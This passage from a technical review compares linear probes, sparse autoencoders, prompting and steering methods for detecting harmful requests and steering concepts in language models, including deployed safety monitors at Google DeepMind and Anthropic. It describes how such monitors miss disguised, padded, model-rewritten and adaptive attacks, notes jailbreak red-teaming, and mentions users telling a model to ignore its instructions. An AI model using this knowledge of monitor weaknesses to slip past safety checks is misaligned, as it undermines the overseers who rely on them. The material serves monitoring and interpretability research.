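so the only thing it lacks is the last term, which comes from the part of the activation that the SAE failed to rebuild.

The part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct hardly mattered on familiar prompts, where the probe on reconstructions scored only 0.0018 below the dense probe. On the new prompts, the gap grew to 0.048. The dense probe ranked about one pair of prompts in 1,000 in the wrong order, and the probe on reconstructions about one in 20. Fine-tuning the SAE on chats reduced the gap by only about a fifth, to 0.039, which suggests that fine-tuning helped the smaller probes mainly by concentrating the concept in fewer features.

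An SAE can discard information that a probe doesn't need on the training prompts but does need on new ones. As a made-up example, suppose one entry of the activation records alarming wording and a fainter one records harmful intent. Openly harmful prompts have the activation (4, 1) and harmless ones (0, 0). The SAE reconstructs the first entry and drops the second. A probe can still separate the training prompts by wording alone. But a disguised request without alarming wording has the activation (0, 1). A dense probe along (4, 1) scores it 1, above the harmless prompts' 0. In the SAE's reconstruction, the request becomes (0, 0), the same as a harmless prompt, so no probe can distinguish the two.

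The experiment suggests, but doesn't prove, that something like this happened with harmful intent. The reconstructions may still contain a direction that works on the new prompts, and training may have found a different one. Fitting a probe to reconstructions of the new prompts would show whether such a direction exists. The experiment also leaves unclear whether the SAE lost one important concept or many small details, and whether Gemma uses what was lost.

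It also doesn't show whether the SAE's encoder or decoder is at fault. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* gives a reason to suspect the encoder. In a toy experiment with three concepts, the training data combined the first with the second and the second with the third, and the test combined the first with the third. Even SAEs trained with the correct answers failed to reconstruct the new combination, while a slower search for the best features for each example recovered all three concepts. A harmful request in an unfamiliar disguise is arguably also a new combination of familiar parts. However, the same paper reports that linear probes can fail on new combinations too, and DeepMind's dense probe did not fail.

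### What the team decided

Smith and colleagues gave lower priority only to research on understanding and improving SAEs themselves, and only "for the moment". They still saw a use for SAEs in exploring puzzling failures, and could imagine returning to the research if someone made progress on the core problems. But they no longer expected SAEs to be a "game-changer" and thought the field had put too much into them.

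The DeepMind team found the harmful-intent result disheartening, but not enough to change course by itself. They also cited other groups' negative results on probing, steering and removing knowledge from models, and known flaws in SAEs, such as features that stay inactive on texts they should match. One team member repeated this in an online exchange with Marks, co-author of *The Geometry of Truth*, who doubted that such probing experiments measure the quality of SAEs at all. DeepMind published a second collection of SAEs, Gemma Scope 2, later in 2025.

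### Harder tests of linear probes

Linear probes reached an AUC of 0.999 on unseen disguises, but other studies found them much less reliable at detecting harmful requests. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on a single collection of harmful prompts plus Alpaca. Accuracy was above 98% on prompts from the same sources, but the probes caught at most 43% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and at most 31% of those in HarmBench. Unlike AUC, these figures depend on the threshold for flagging a request, so a badly placed threshold could explain part of the failure. It can't explain all of it, because one probe flagged about 10% of the harmless prompts in another collection and none of the requests in HarmBench.

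To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the prompts with harmless content while keeping the sentence structure. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these prompts. When GPT-4o also rephrased them, the probes classified 83% to 100% correctly. Evidently the probes relied heavily on the phrasing typical of harmful prompts in such collections. DeepMind's training set probably reduced this reliance, because it included harmful requests disguised in various ways and harmless prompts that quoted harmful ones.

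Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, used a broader training set and still found a large drop in performance on new datasets. The benchmark contains about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, covering harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material, such as emails, that an AI agent reads while working). Fomin trained the probes on all the datasets except one, tested them on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. Two similar datasets counted as one, so there were 17 rounds. On Llama-3.1-8B, the dense probe's AUC was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts and 0.912 when they came from a new one. The SAE probe's AUC on new datasets was 0.838.

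At a fixed cut-off, the SAE probe was 74.5% accurate and the dense probe 81.8%. Nearly three-quarters of this gap comes from a single large dataset of hidden instructions, where the SAE probe got 26% right. The SAE probe was more accurate on nine of the 17 datasets. The ranking also varied by model. The SAE probe was more accurate on Gemma-3-27B (76.2% against 68.3%) but slightly less accurate on a larger Llama model.

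Fomin also tested how accurately a classifier could identify the dataset a prompt came from. On Llama-3.1-8B, it was right 96.6% of the time using SAE features and 86.4% using raw activations from the same layer, so using SAE features did not prevent a classifier from learning the quirks of a dataset. Removing the 14 features that Fomin identified as shortcuts barely changed the AUC, because the remaining features contained much the same information.

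### Probes in deployed monitoring

Despite these weaknesses, AI companies have started to use probes in their products, mainly because probes read activations that the main model has already computed and so need little extra computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. Even a small separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token.

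*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that informed the probes now used in Gemini, Google's chatbot, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly with short prompts, because training on very long ones was 22 times as expensive. They then tested the probes on prompts padded with computer code to as much as a million tokens.

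A linear probe that averages its score over all tokens missed 99% of the attacks in these long prompts. A short harmful request barely changes the average, since 100 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 carry only about 0.01% of the weight. Taking the highest score instead of the average finds the request, but with so many tokens there is also a good chance that a harmless one scores high. One probe of this type flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests combines the two methods by taking a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and using the highest of these averages as the score.

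| Detector | Long-prompt attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Attacks rewritten by Gemini missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Selected probe with windows | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 55.4% | 10.6% | 41.8% | 3.71% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4% | 10.6% | 33.9% | 2.21% |
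| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

The weighted error in the last column includes false alarms, and a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. The selected probe comes close to the better two prompted models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. It recognises known jailbreaks better than they do, but does much worse than Flash when another model has rewritten the attack as a story. The simple linear probe's 70.5% is far from the near-perfect result of March 2025. The two probes read the tokens differently, and this one had no jailbreaks in its training data, whereas Smith and colleagues trained on four.

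In a cascade, the probe classifies the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a prompted model. When the probe passed about 8% of prompts to Flash, the error was lower than with either detector alone, although the error bars are wide. Kramár and colleagues don't consider the problem solved, since their methods did little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

Anthropic has developed a similar two-stage system to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads all layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 while the model writes its answer. If the probe's score is high, a separate classifier, fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, examines the exchange, and the final decision combines both scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the whole system refused 0.05%. The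 system needed about a fortieth of the compute of an earlier version that ran a fine-tuned classifier on every exchange. Testers spent about 1,700 hours trying to break the system and found one serious weakness, but no jailbreak that worked on all eight target questions. On some 7,000 recorded attempts, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that the probe almost matched the Haiku classifier and made different mistakes from it, so averaging their scores caught more attacks than either alone.

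How well a prompted detector works depends a lot on the prompt. Fomin asked Llama-3.1-8B to judge whether texts contained hidden instructions, using four wordings. The share it caught ranged from 11% to 93%, but the wording that caught 93% also flagged 19% of harmless texts. At a false-alarm rate of about 3.5%, the best wording caught 46% and the dense probe caught 68%. On openly harmful requests, LlamaGuard, a model fine-tuned to recognise them, did better than the probe, catching 97% compared with 65% to 70%.

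Prompts can also make probes better. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, added a question to the end of each passage, such as whether it contained violence, and trained a probe on GPT-4o's activations at the last token. The probe needed fewer labelled examples than an ordinary one and generalised at least as well to other languages and to longer conversations, but the model had to do extra computing to process the question. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) describes a method that reduces this extra computing. It adds the instruction to a temporary copy of the model's stored computation and discards the copy afterwards, so the model doesn't have to process the user's text twice.

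### SAE detectors in production

Tillman and Mossing, at OpenAI, also tested SAE probes and got better results than DeepMind had. Their probes used an SAE with about 500,000 features, max-pooled over the text, and beat ordinary probes at detecting harassment, violence and false answers to factual questions. But the ordinary probes read only the last token, an imbalance that had also favoured SAEs in earlier comparisons. When the test data differed from the training data, the SAE probes generalised worse than ordinary ones in two of four cases. They didn't compare either method with fine-tuning, but they mention that a much smaller moderation model, fine-tuned on different and more plentiful data, did as well as their best probes or slightly better.

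The strongest evidence for SAE detectors comes from a deployed system. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a filter that the interpretability company Goodfire built in 2025 for the Japanese technology group Rakuten. The filter finds names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages that users send to Rakuten's AI agents. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, processes each message alongside the main system, and a probe classifies every token. For privacy reasons, Goodfire had to train the probes on synthetic data, which differed greatly from the real messages in English and Japanese. SAE probes found more of the personal data in real messages than probes on raw activations did, and Rakuten deployed them.

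The baselines were better than in most favourable SAE studies. They included attention probes, which Goodfire tuned extensively, and every method classified individual tokens, so one-sided pooling can't explain the SAE probes' advantage. The choice of classifier might explain some of it. The main probe on raw activations used XGBoost, which builds decision trees that split on one entry at a time. Like max-pooling, this suits dictionary features better than raw activations. Goodfire also tried logistic regression and kept whichever classifier performed best on synthetic data, but that classifier may not be the best on real messages.

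A stronger alternative was DeBERTa, a much smaller language model that Goodfire had fine-tuned for the task. It did as well as the SAE probe at finding each item's exact boundaries, and better when a partial match was enough. Goodfire defends the SAE by arguing that a company can add probes for new kinds of data at almost no extra cost, without retraining or disturbing the existing ones. Probes on raw activations have most of this advantage too.

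The SAE probe beat direct prompting of the same Llama model by a wider margin, with an F1 score of 96% against 51%. Larger prompted models performed about as well as the probe, but GPT-5 Mini cost ten times as much and Claude Opus 4.1 about 500 times as much.

Goodfire suggests several reasons why its results differ from DeepMind's, including the larger shift from training to real data, a smaller dictionary relative to the model, and the Japanese text. Its own tests give some support to the last reason. On synthetic data, SAE probes were ahead in Japanese and in the mixed set but not in English alone. Kantamneni and colleagues trained only on English prompts, so their study could not have found such an advantage.

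SAE detectors also need more memory and computation than ordinary probes, because the encoder has to be loaded and run on every token. *GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) reduces this overhead by computing only the features that a detector needs. Each detector turns about four features into yes-or-no values and combines them with a few logic gates, so a person can read the whole rule. Across 24 tasks on Gemma-2-9B, the detectors averaged 80.5% accuracy, about 1.2 percentage points below probes that use all 16,000 features. With 1,000 detectors running at once, the model still processed text at 97% to 98% of its normal speed.

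## Detecting and steering 500 concepts in one benchmark

The comparisons on labelled concepts and harmful requests measured only detection. In *AxBench*, Wu and colleagues tested both detection and steering, using the same concepts, training examples and models. If a method does well at one task and badly at the other, the difference must come from the task itself or how the benchmark scores it.

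### Where the concepts and texts come from

Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features, publishes automatic labels for the Gemma Scope dictionaries. Wu and colleagues sampled 500 of these labels for each of four settings: layers 10 and 20 of the Gemma-2-2B chat model, and layers 20 and 31 of the Gemma-2-9B chat model. A typical concept is "terms related to online gambling and casinos". Because every concept is the label of a dictionary feature, the dictionary always has a feature that supposedly matches, which seems to give SAEs an advantage.

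For each concept, GPT-4o-mini answered 72 ordinary instructions and worked the concept into its answers. The results can be strange. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, reproduces an example where the instruction asks what a fixed asset is in finance and the concept is biochemical compounds. The answer compares a fixed asset to a protein structure.

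Another 72 training examples lack the concept. These are Gemma's own answers to other instructions and are the same for every concept. Wu and colleagues report that the data for one concept cost less than a cent, so they could afford to generate training data for all of a dictionary's roughly 16,000 labels.

The detection test uses about 72 new texts per concept. Some are hard negatives, which use a word associated with the concept in another sense. For the gambling concept, a hard negative could be a text about computer chips. GPT-4o-mini creates these texts by listing phrases related to the concept, keeping those with several meanings, and writing a response that uses one of the other meanings. The training set has no hard negatives, so a detector that has only learned which words go with the concept should misclassify some of them.

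Each method scores every token of a text. The paper describes the text's overall score as the highest token score in one place and as the mean in another. This inconsistency is less worrying than it would be in Kantamneni and colleagues' dispute with Anthropic, because the pooling here combines finished scores, not separate entries of the activations.

For the steering test, Wu and colleagues took ten instructions per concept from AlpacaEval, a public collection, and had the steered model answer each in up to 128 tokens. They tried 14 strengths for every edit. They used five of the instructions to pick the best strength for that concept and the other five to calculate the reported score. Prompting and fine-tuning have no strength setting, so the selection step does not apply to them.

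### The steering score

A language model acts as judge and gives each response three ratings of 0, 1 or 2: how well it incorporates the concept ($C$), how closely it relates to the instruction ($I$), and how fluent it is ($F$). The overall score is their harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give $3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5$, a little below the ordinary average of 1.67. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so a model gets 0 if it answers perfectly but never mentions the concept, or if it mentions the concept in gibberish.

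This makes low averages easy to misread as a sign that the model is usually steered a little. The lowest score above zero is 1, for ratings of 1, 1 and 1, so the SAEs' average of 0.165 means that at least 83.5% of their responses scored zero. For the linear probe, at least 90% scored zero.

### The results side by side

ReFT-r1 is a new method from Wu and colleagues that trains one direction for both detection and steering. The supervised steering vector is also one direction, but it is trained only to make responses with the concept more probable. LoReFT learns small edits to the activations at several layers, and Wu and colleagues group it with fine-tuning. The bag-of-words classifier runs logistic regression on word counts, without using the model's internal activations.

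| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Bag of words | 0.914 | – |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its automatic label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
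| LoRA | – | 0.615 |

These are averages over the four settings. A method's rank in one column is a poor guide to its rank in the other. The two best detectors are poor at steering, and the probe steers worse than either SAE method. SAEs did badly at steering, but most other ways of finding a single direction did no better, and only difference in means and ReFT-r1 beat them.

The top three detection methods don't differ significantly, and their order depends on the layer. ReFT-r1 had the highest AUC in three settings but dropped to 0.869 at layer 31 of the larger model, where prompting (0.943) and the probe (0.942) were best. Prompting may be slightly better at detection than its average suggests. It rates each text 0, 1 or 2, so many pairs of texts tie, and the AUC counts each tie as half a correct ordering.

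The gaps between methods widen when the concept is rare. Wu and colleagues added 3,600 texts without the concept, so that about 1% of texts contained it, and measured F1 at the best cut-off for each method. At layer 10 of the smaller model, difference in means fell from 0.918 to 0.711, prompting from 0.854 to 0.444 and the SAE from 0.765 to 0.281. The SAE's score fell the most, although its features are inactive on most texts by design, which might have been expected to help.

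Prompting's lead at steering comes almost entirely from its results on the larger model. On Gemma-2-2B, prompting scored 0.698 and 0.731 on the two lists of concepts, and LoReFT scored 0.701 and 0.722. On Gemma-2-9B, prompting rose to about 1.07 on both lists, while LoReFT stayed below 0.78. Full fine-tuning averaged 0.676, but Wu and colleagues had the resources to test it only on the smaller model and for 20 concepts.

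Directions also steered better from the earlier of the two layers in each model. ReFT-r1 scored 0.633 at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, not far from prompting, and only 0.401 at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B. In the larger model, the score for difference in means fell by about half from the earlier layer to the later one. Perhaps a late edit leaves the model too few layers to work the concept into a sensible response. The averages in the table include both good and bad layers for steering, so a researcher who can choose the layer could get better results than those averages.

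The gap between difference in means and SAEs looks smaller when measured by win rate. Wu and colleagues compared each method's score with the SAE's on each concept, counting ties as half a win. The win rate was 58.7% for difference in means, 81.8% for ReFT-r1 and 94.5% for prompting.

### Choosing the SAE feature with labelled examples

The ordinary SAE entry uses the feature whose automatic label supplied the concept. This puts the SAE at a disadvantage, because it doesn't use the 144 training examples that the probe and most of the other methods learn from. Wu and colleagues therefore also tried using those examples to choose the feature. They measured each feature's highest strength on each training text, calculated how well this separated texts with the concept from texts without it (the AUC), and picked the feature with the highest score.

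Average detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, closing about 90% of the gap to difference in means. Evidently the dictionary often contains a feature that tracks the concept, but that feature isn't the one labelled with the concept. As with Kantamneni and colleagues' Italian feature, finding it takes labelled examples, and difference in means gives a slightly better detector from the same examples.

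Wrong labels can explain most of the SAE's deficit at detection, but replacing the labelled feature with the best detector didn't improve steering. The average steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157.

A partial explanation is that an SAE detects with a feature's encoder direction but steers with its decoder direction. Selecting features by AUC tests only the encoder direction, so it doesn't show how adding the decoder direction will affect the model's output. The explanation is only partial because the linear probe uses one direction for both tasks and has an even larger gap between detection and steering.

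Choosing features better might still help. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) report steering scores close to LoRA's with features they selected and labelled using a supervised procedure.

The SAEs' poor results are unlikely to be due mainly to a mismatch between dictionary and model. For Gemma-2-2B, Wu and colleagues had to use dictionaries trained on the base model, not on the chat version they were steering. But detection with automatic labels was worse on Gemma-2-9B (0.631 and 0.659), which didn't have this mismatch, than on Gemma-2-2B (0.735 and 0.755).

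### Training one direction for both jobs

ReFT-r1 stands for rank-1 representation fine-tuning. It learns a single direction $w$ of length 1 and leaves the model's weights alone. During training, each token $i$ gets a detection score, and the average of the $k$ highest scores in the text sets the strength of the edit at every token:

$$a_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_i \cdot w), \qquad h_i \leftarrow h_i + \left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \mathrm{Top}K} a_j\right) w$$

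Suppose four tokens score 0, 3, 1 and 5, and $k$ is 2. The two highest scores average 4, so the method adds $4w$ to all four activations. Training then adjusts $w$ to minimise

$$L = -\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) + \lambda \sum_{j \notin \mathrm{Top}K} a_j$$

where $P$ is the probability that the edited model assigns to each token of the desired response. The penalty covers the scores outside the top $k$, here 0 and 1, and pushes them towards zero so that the direction responds to only a few tokens.

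Detection and steering depend on each other in this set-up. If $w$ doesn't activate on a text about the concept, the strength is zero and the edit can't make the response more probable. If $w$ activates strongly but points in an unhelpful direction, adding it makes the response less probable. Training favours directions that avoid both problems. After training, people use $w$ just like a difference-in-means direction.

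The probe, trained only to detect concepts, and the supervised steering vector, trained only to steer, both scored below 0.1 at steering. ReFT-r1, trained to do both, scored 0.543. It also had the highest concept rating of the directions tested at any given instruction rating. These results seem to support Wu and colleagues' suggestion that learning both jobs together may be the key to progress.

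Four months later, the follow-up by Wu, Yu and colleagues weakened that explanation. They again trained a plain steering vector with the usual objective, which makes the desired response probable and has no detection term. But they drew a random steering strength at each training step and tuned hyperparameters such as the learning rate. The vector scored 0.663, 0.568, 0.788 and 0.580 in the four settings, better than ReFT-r1 in each, so good steering does not require training for detection.

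The original steering vector may have failed because it was trained without a multiplier but then scaled by quite different amounts in the steering test. ReFT-r1 was trained at a range of strengths, since its training strength depends on the text. When Wu, Yu and colleagues left out the random strengths, results varied much more between training runs. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, also got much better results from a supervised steering vector. On Gemma-2-2B, it raised the concept rating by 0.706, about as much as ReFT-r1 (0.683), but lowered the instruction rating more (0.541 against 0.319).

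Training ReFT-r1 for both detection and steering may still be worthwhile for someone who wants to monitor and change a concept with the same direction. The follow-up measured only steering and suppression, so its results don't show whether the better steering vectors also detect concepts well.

Wu, Yu and colleagues improved steering further with an objective called RePS. It trains a direction so that adding it to the activations makes a response with the concept more probable than the ordinary response, and removing it makes the response with the concept less probable than the ordinary one. A single vector trained this way averaged 0.720, close to LoReFT's original 0.741 but behind prompting.

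### Limits of the benchmark

*AxBench* takits concepts from Neuronpedia's automatic labels, which can be wrong. Wu and colleagues say that these labels lean towards particular words and miss more abstract ideas, and that this partly explains the SAE's poor results. If a label misdescribes its feature, *AxBench* tests the feature on a concept it never represented. The list also contains few of the things people most want to steer, such as honesty or a tendency to flatter, and steering those is a different kind of task from working casino vocabulary into an answer about finance.

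Synthetic texts make detection easier than it would be in practice. The bag-of-words classifier reached 0.914 without using any activations, which Wu and colleagues attribute to statistical quirks of text from language models. Detectors can take at least two shortcuts. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the positive examples and Gemma wrote the ordinary negative ones, so a detector can partly rely on style. The instructions for the positive examples also match the concept's genre (text, code or mathematics), while the negative examples are a fixed mixture of 70% text, 15% code and 15% mathematics. A detector for a programming concept could therefore rule out most of the ordinary negatives just by recognising code.

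Hard negatives reduce the first problem, because GPT-4o-mini wrote those too, but they make up only part of the test. Methods that learn from the training examples can pick up such shortcuts, whereas an SAE feature chosen by its automatic label can't. Some of the 0.25 gap between that feature and difference in means may therefore come from the data. In later experiments, Wu, Yu and colleagues corrected how instructions were matched to genres.

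The judge seems consistent, but it may be biased. Wu, Yu and colleagues found that three repeated runs gave similar scores, with the best steering scores at most 0.05 apart. But they also found that vectors trained without the end-of-response marker got high scores, and suspected that the judge gives longer answers higher scores, a bias that repeated runs wouldn't reveal.

The 128-token limit on responses probably lowered prompting's scores. When Wu, Yu and colleagues allowed longer responses, steering scores rose for almost all the prompted models, and the average was highest at 768 tokens. With that limit, they tested 100 concepts on two newer, larger models. Prompting scored 1.486 on Gemma-3-12B and 1.547 on Gemma-3-27B, while the best steering vectors scored 1.230 and 1.269. The original study's main steering result therefore does not seem to depend on its use of small models.

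Prompting has a built-in advantage in this benchmark because all the models are chat models trained to follow written instructions, and "mention this topic in your answer" is an instruction. Having another language model write the steering prompts also helps. To measure how much, Yang and colleagues tested a fixed instruction with the concept filled in. On Gemma-2-2B, the model-written prompts raised the concept rating by 0.957 and lowered the instruction rating by 0.111. The fixed instruction raised the concept rating by 0.765 and lowered the instruction rating by 0.304, which still compares well with most steering vectors.

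One steering method now scores higher than prompting on the benchmark's leaderboard. *HyperSteer* (2025) describes a network that, like prompting, takes a written description of the desired behaviour, which it uses to generate a steering vector. Stanford NLP's *Concept detection leaderboard* page, which also covers steering, gives the method an average of 0.917, against 0.894 for prompting. But the 0.917 covers only layer 20 of each of the two models. Prompting averages 0.903 on those same settings, which reduces the lead to 0.014. HyperSteer scored slightly below prompting on steering prompts that the network had not seen in training.

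A method can also score well on steering while damaging the model in other ways, since *AxBench* checks only fluency and relevance to the instruction. Yang and colleagues reran the comparison in October 2026 with 23 methods, new training examples and the same 500-concept design. They added tests of knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. One recent method, which adjusts the strength of its edit at each token, beat prompting on the original *AxBench* score. But when they counted the wider side effects, no method that edits activations produced more of the concept than prompting without also doing more harm. On Gemma-2-2B, the linear probe and both SAE methods were again among the weakest, improving the overall score by less than 0.1.

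The same study tested whether steering carries over from English prompts to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish ones. On Gemma-2-2B, prompting kept all of its improvement in the overall score, ReFT-r1 kept 66% and difference in means kept 46%. The concept usually still appeared in the responses, but they were less fluent and relevant.

Prompting loses its advantage over steering when a user tries to override the prompt. Wu, Yu and colleagues applied 20 rules for suppressing a behaviour, either by prompting the model or by steering it away from the behaviour with a vector, and then had users tell the model to ignore its instructions. On Gemma-3-27B, a prompt placed before the user's message scored 0.275 on the same 0-to-2 scale, and a vector trained with RePS scored 0.734. Without such an attack, on ordinary concepts from the benchmark, prompting was also better at suppression (1.258 against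 1.031). Larger models were easier to attack this way because they are better at following instructions, including the instruction to ignore earlier ones.

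## Repeating the steering comparison with better-chosen features

In *AxBench*, SAE features steered poorly whether Wu and colleagues chose them by automatic label or with labelled examples. Both methods depend only on which texts activate a feature. Later studies also looked at how a feature changes the model's output, and some got much higher steering scores.

### Input and output features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which respond to a pattern in the text the model reads, from output features, which make the model more likely to write particular words. To find the words a feature promotes, they multiply its decoder direction by the matrix the model uses to turn its final activation into a score for every possible next token, and keep the 20 highest-scoring tokens.

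A feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that are also on this list. The output score requires running the model:

1. Give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,".
2. Raise the feature's strength by ten times the strength of the most active feature.
3. Find the token on the list that the model now ranks highest, and compute

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

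where $r$ is the token's rank, $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary and $p$ is the token's probability.

4. Subtract the value of $P$ without the edit.

Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the first factor reduces the score by less than half a percent even for a token ranked 1,000th. In practice, the score is close to the probability of the promoted word. Computing it takes about six seconds per feature and requires no texts about the concept.

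One of the paper's examples is a feature at layer 8 whose list consists of variants of "primary". Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is almost zero. Steering with it does nothing useful at moderate strengths, and at a high strength the model repeats "school", as if continuing the phrase "primary school". Another example, a feature at layer 22, has variants of "hair" on its list, an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. When steered with it at the right strength, the model continues "She saw a" with a sentence about a girl with messy hair.

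Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. High input scores were common in the first half of each model, high output scores were common in the last third, and few features had both. Automatic labels describe the texts that activate a feature, so they are a poor guide to which features can steer the model.

### Filtering the benchmark's features

The researchers then reran *AxBench* on the larger model without the features whose output scores were below 0.1. The remaining features averaged 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, about three times the original SAE scores of 0.191 and 0.140. They beat difference in means at both layers and ReFT-r1 at layer 31. Prompting still scored much higher, at about 1.07.

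The filter accounts for only part of this improvement, because Arad and colleagues already got 0.293 and 0.387 without it. They suggest that their different sample of instructions or an unstable judge may explain the rest. How they combined the ratings probably contributed too. Wu and colleagues calculated the harmonic mean for each response and then averaged, whereas Arad and colleagues averaged each rating over five responses and then calculated the harmonic mean. Suppose one response is fluent and full of the concept but ignores the instruction (ratings of 2, 2 and 0), and another is fluent and relevant but lacks the concept (2, 0 and 2). Both score 0 under the original rule, but under the new rule the average ratings are 2, 1 and 1, which gives 1.2. The new rule never gives a lower score than the original. The filter raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31 compared with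 Arad and colleagues' own unfiltered run.

The filter also removes a concept from the test if its feature has a low output score, rather than finding a better feature for it. In the sample from all layers, a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of features, so the filter doesn't help anyone steer towards those concepts. The remaining concepts may also be easier for every method, because a feature gets a high output score by promoting a specific word, and mentioning hair is easier than working an abstract theme into an answer. The other methods' scores cover all 500 concepts per layer. Rerunning difference in means on only the remaining concepts would show how much of the SAE's improvement comes from testing it on easier concepts.

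### Labels from Stack Exchange tags

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automatic labels altogether. They used posts from 11 forums on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They treated each feature in a dictionary as a simple detector that flags a post if the feature is active on more than a certain share of its tokens. For every pair of a tag and a feature, they tried thresholds from 5% to 95% and kept the best calibrated F1:

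$$F_1^c = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + c\,FP + FN}, \qquad c = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

$TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of hits, false alarms and misses, and $\pi$ is the share of posts with the tag. Ordinary F1 depends on how common a tag is, so scores for rare and common tags aren't comparable. The factor $c$ corrects for this by adjusting F1 to what it would be if every tag appeared on the same share of posts, $\pi_0$. Jørgensen and Hansen set $\pi_0$ to 0.001. For a tag on 1% of posts, $c$ is then about 10, so a false alarm counts ten times as much as a miss. This favours high thresholds, which stop a feature from matching a tag because of passing mentions.

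They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best pairs. To steer, they held the feature at a fixed strength on every token. They chose the strength separately for each feature from 20 values, using 20 instructions and repeated cross-validation. Wu and colleagues had also chosen a strength for each concept, but using only five instructions, so their choices were noisier.

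On Gemma-2-9B, steering with features matched to tags from several forums worked about as well as the LoRA reference from *AxBench*, but prompting still worked better. The method did not produce good steering on Llama-3.1-8B, where the researchers used a different collection of SAEs.

This rerun was not a like-for-like comparison, because the LoRA score comes from the original concepts and a tag such as "baseball" is simpler than most automatic labels. Prompting also scored higher on the tags than on the automatic labels, which suggests that the tags make the task easier in general. The concept rating alone is better evidence, because prompting and SAE steering were both tested on the same tags. Prompting had a large lead on this rating with automatic labels, but most of it disappeared with tags. The selected features therefore do produce the concepts they are labelled with, but they often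 damage the rest of the answer. With a "China" feature active, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a list of sights in Beijing. The judge gave this full marks for the concept and 0 for relevance, so the overall score was 0.

The judge also made mistakes. It gave 0 for the concept "Spain" when the model wrote a code comment in Spanish, and 0 for "cavalry" when the model turned a sentence about a chicken into one about a horse. In a small trial, Danish students gave higher scores than the judge on some ratings, but Jørgensen and Hansen found no clear evidence of bias.

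Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference. This is surprising, because the rest of the procedure selects features purely by what they detect, and in *AxBench* that hadn't improved steering at all. The studies' different search methods probably explain this. Wu and colleagues started with a fixed concept and had to use the best available feature, however poor. Jørgensen and Hansen searched all pairs of tags and features and kept the closest matches, so they never tested steering on tags without a good feature. If this is right, dictionaries contain many features that steer well, but often not for the concept a user has in mind.

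*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that when several features were selected together, those most strongly associated with a behaviour were not the best set for steering, across several steering methods and tasks. A dictionary can split one concept among several features, and ranking features by association may include some of them and miss others that would work about as well. The paper suggests finding the missed ones by looking for features whose directions closely match a probe's.

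### What a truth probe reads and what the model uses

A feature that closely matches a probe's direction may not affect the model's behaviour. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested this with a probe that separates true from false statements. They told Gemma-2-9B to answer "True" or "False" deceptively and read its activations at layer 20, where the probe had an AUC of 0.98.

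The researchers ranked the dictionary's 16,384 features in two ways. One ranking used the dot product between the feature's decoder direction and the probe's direction. The other used the gradient, which estimates how much a small change in the feature's strength would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. The researchers then removed groups of features from the activation and counted how often the model's answer changed:

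| What they removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features high in both rankings | 12.1% |
| 16 features closest to the probe's direction | 6.8% |
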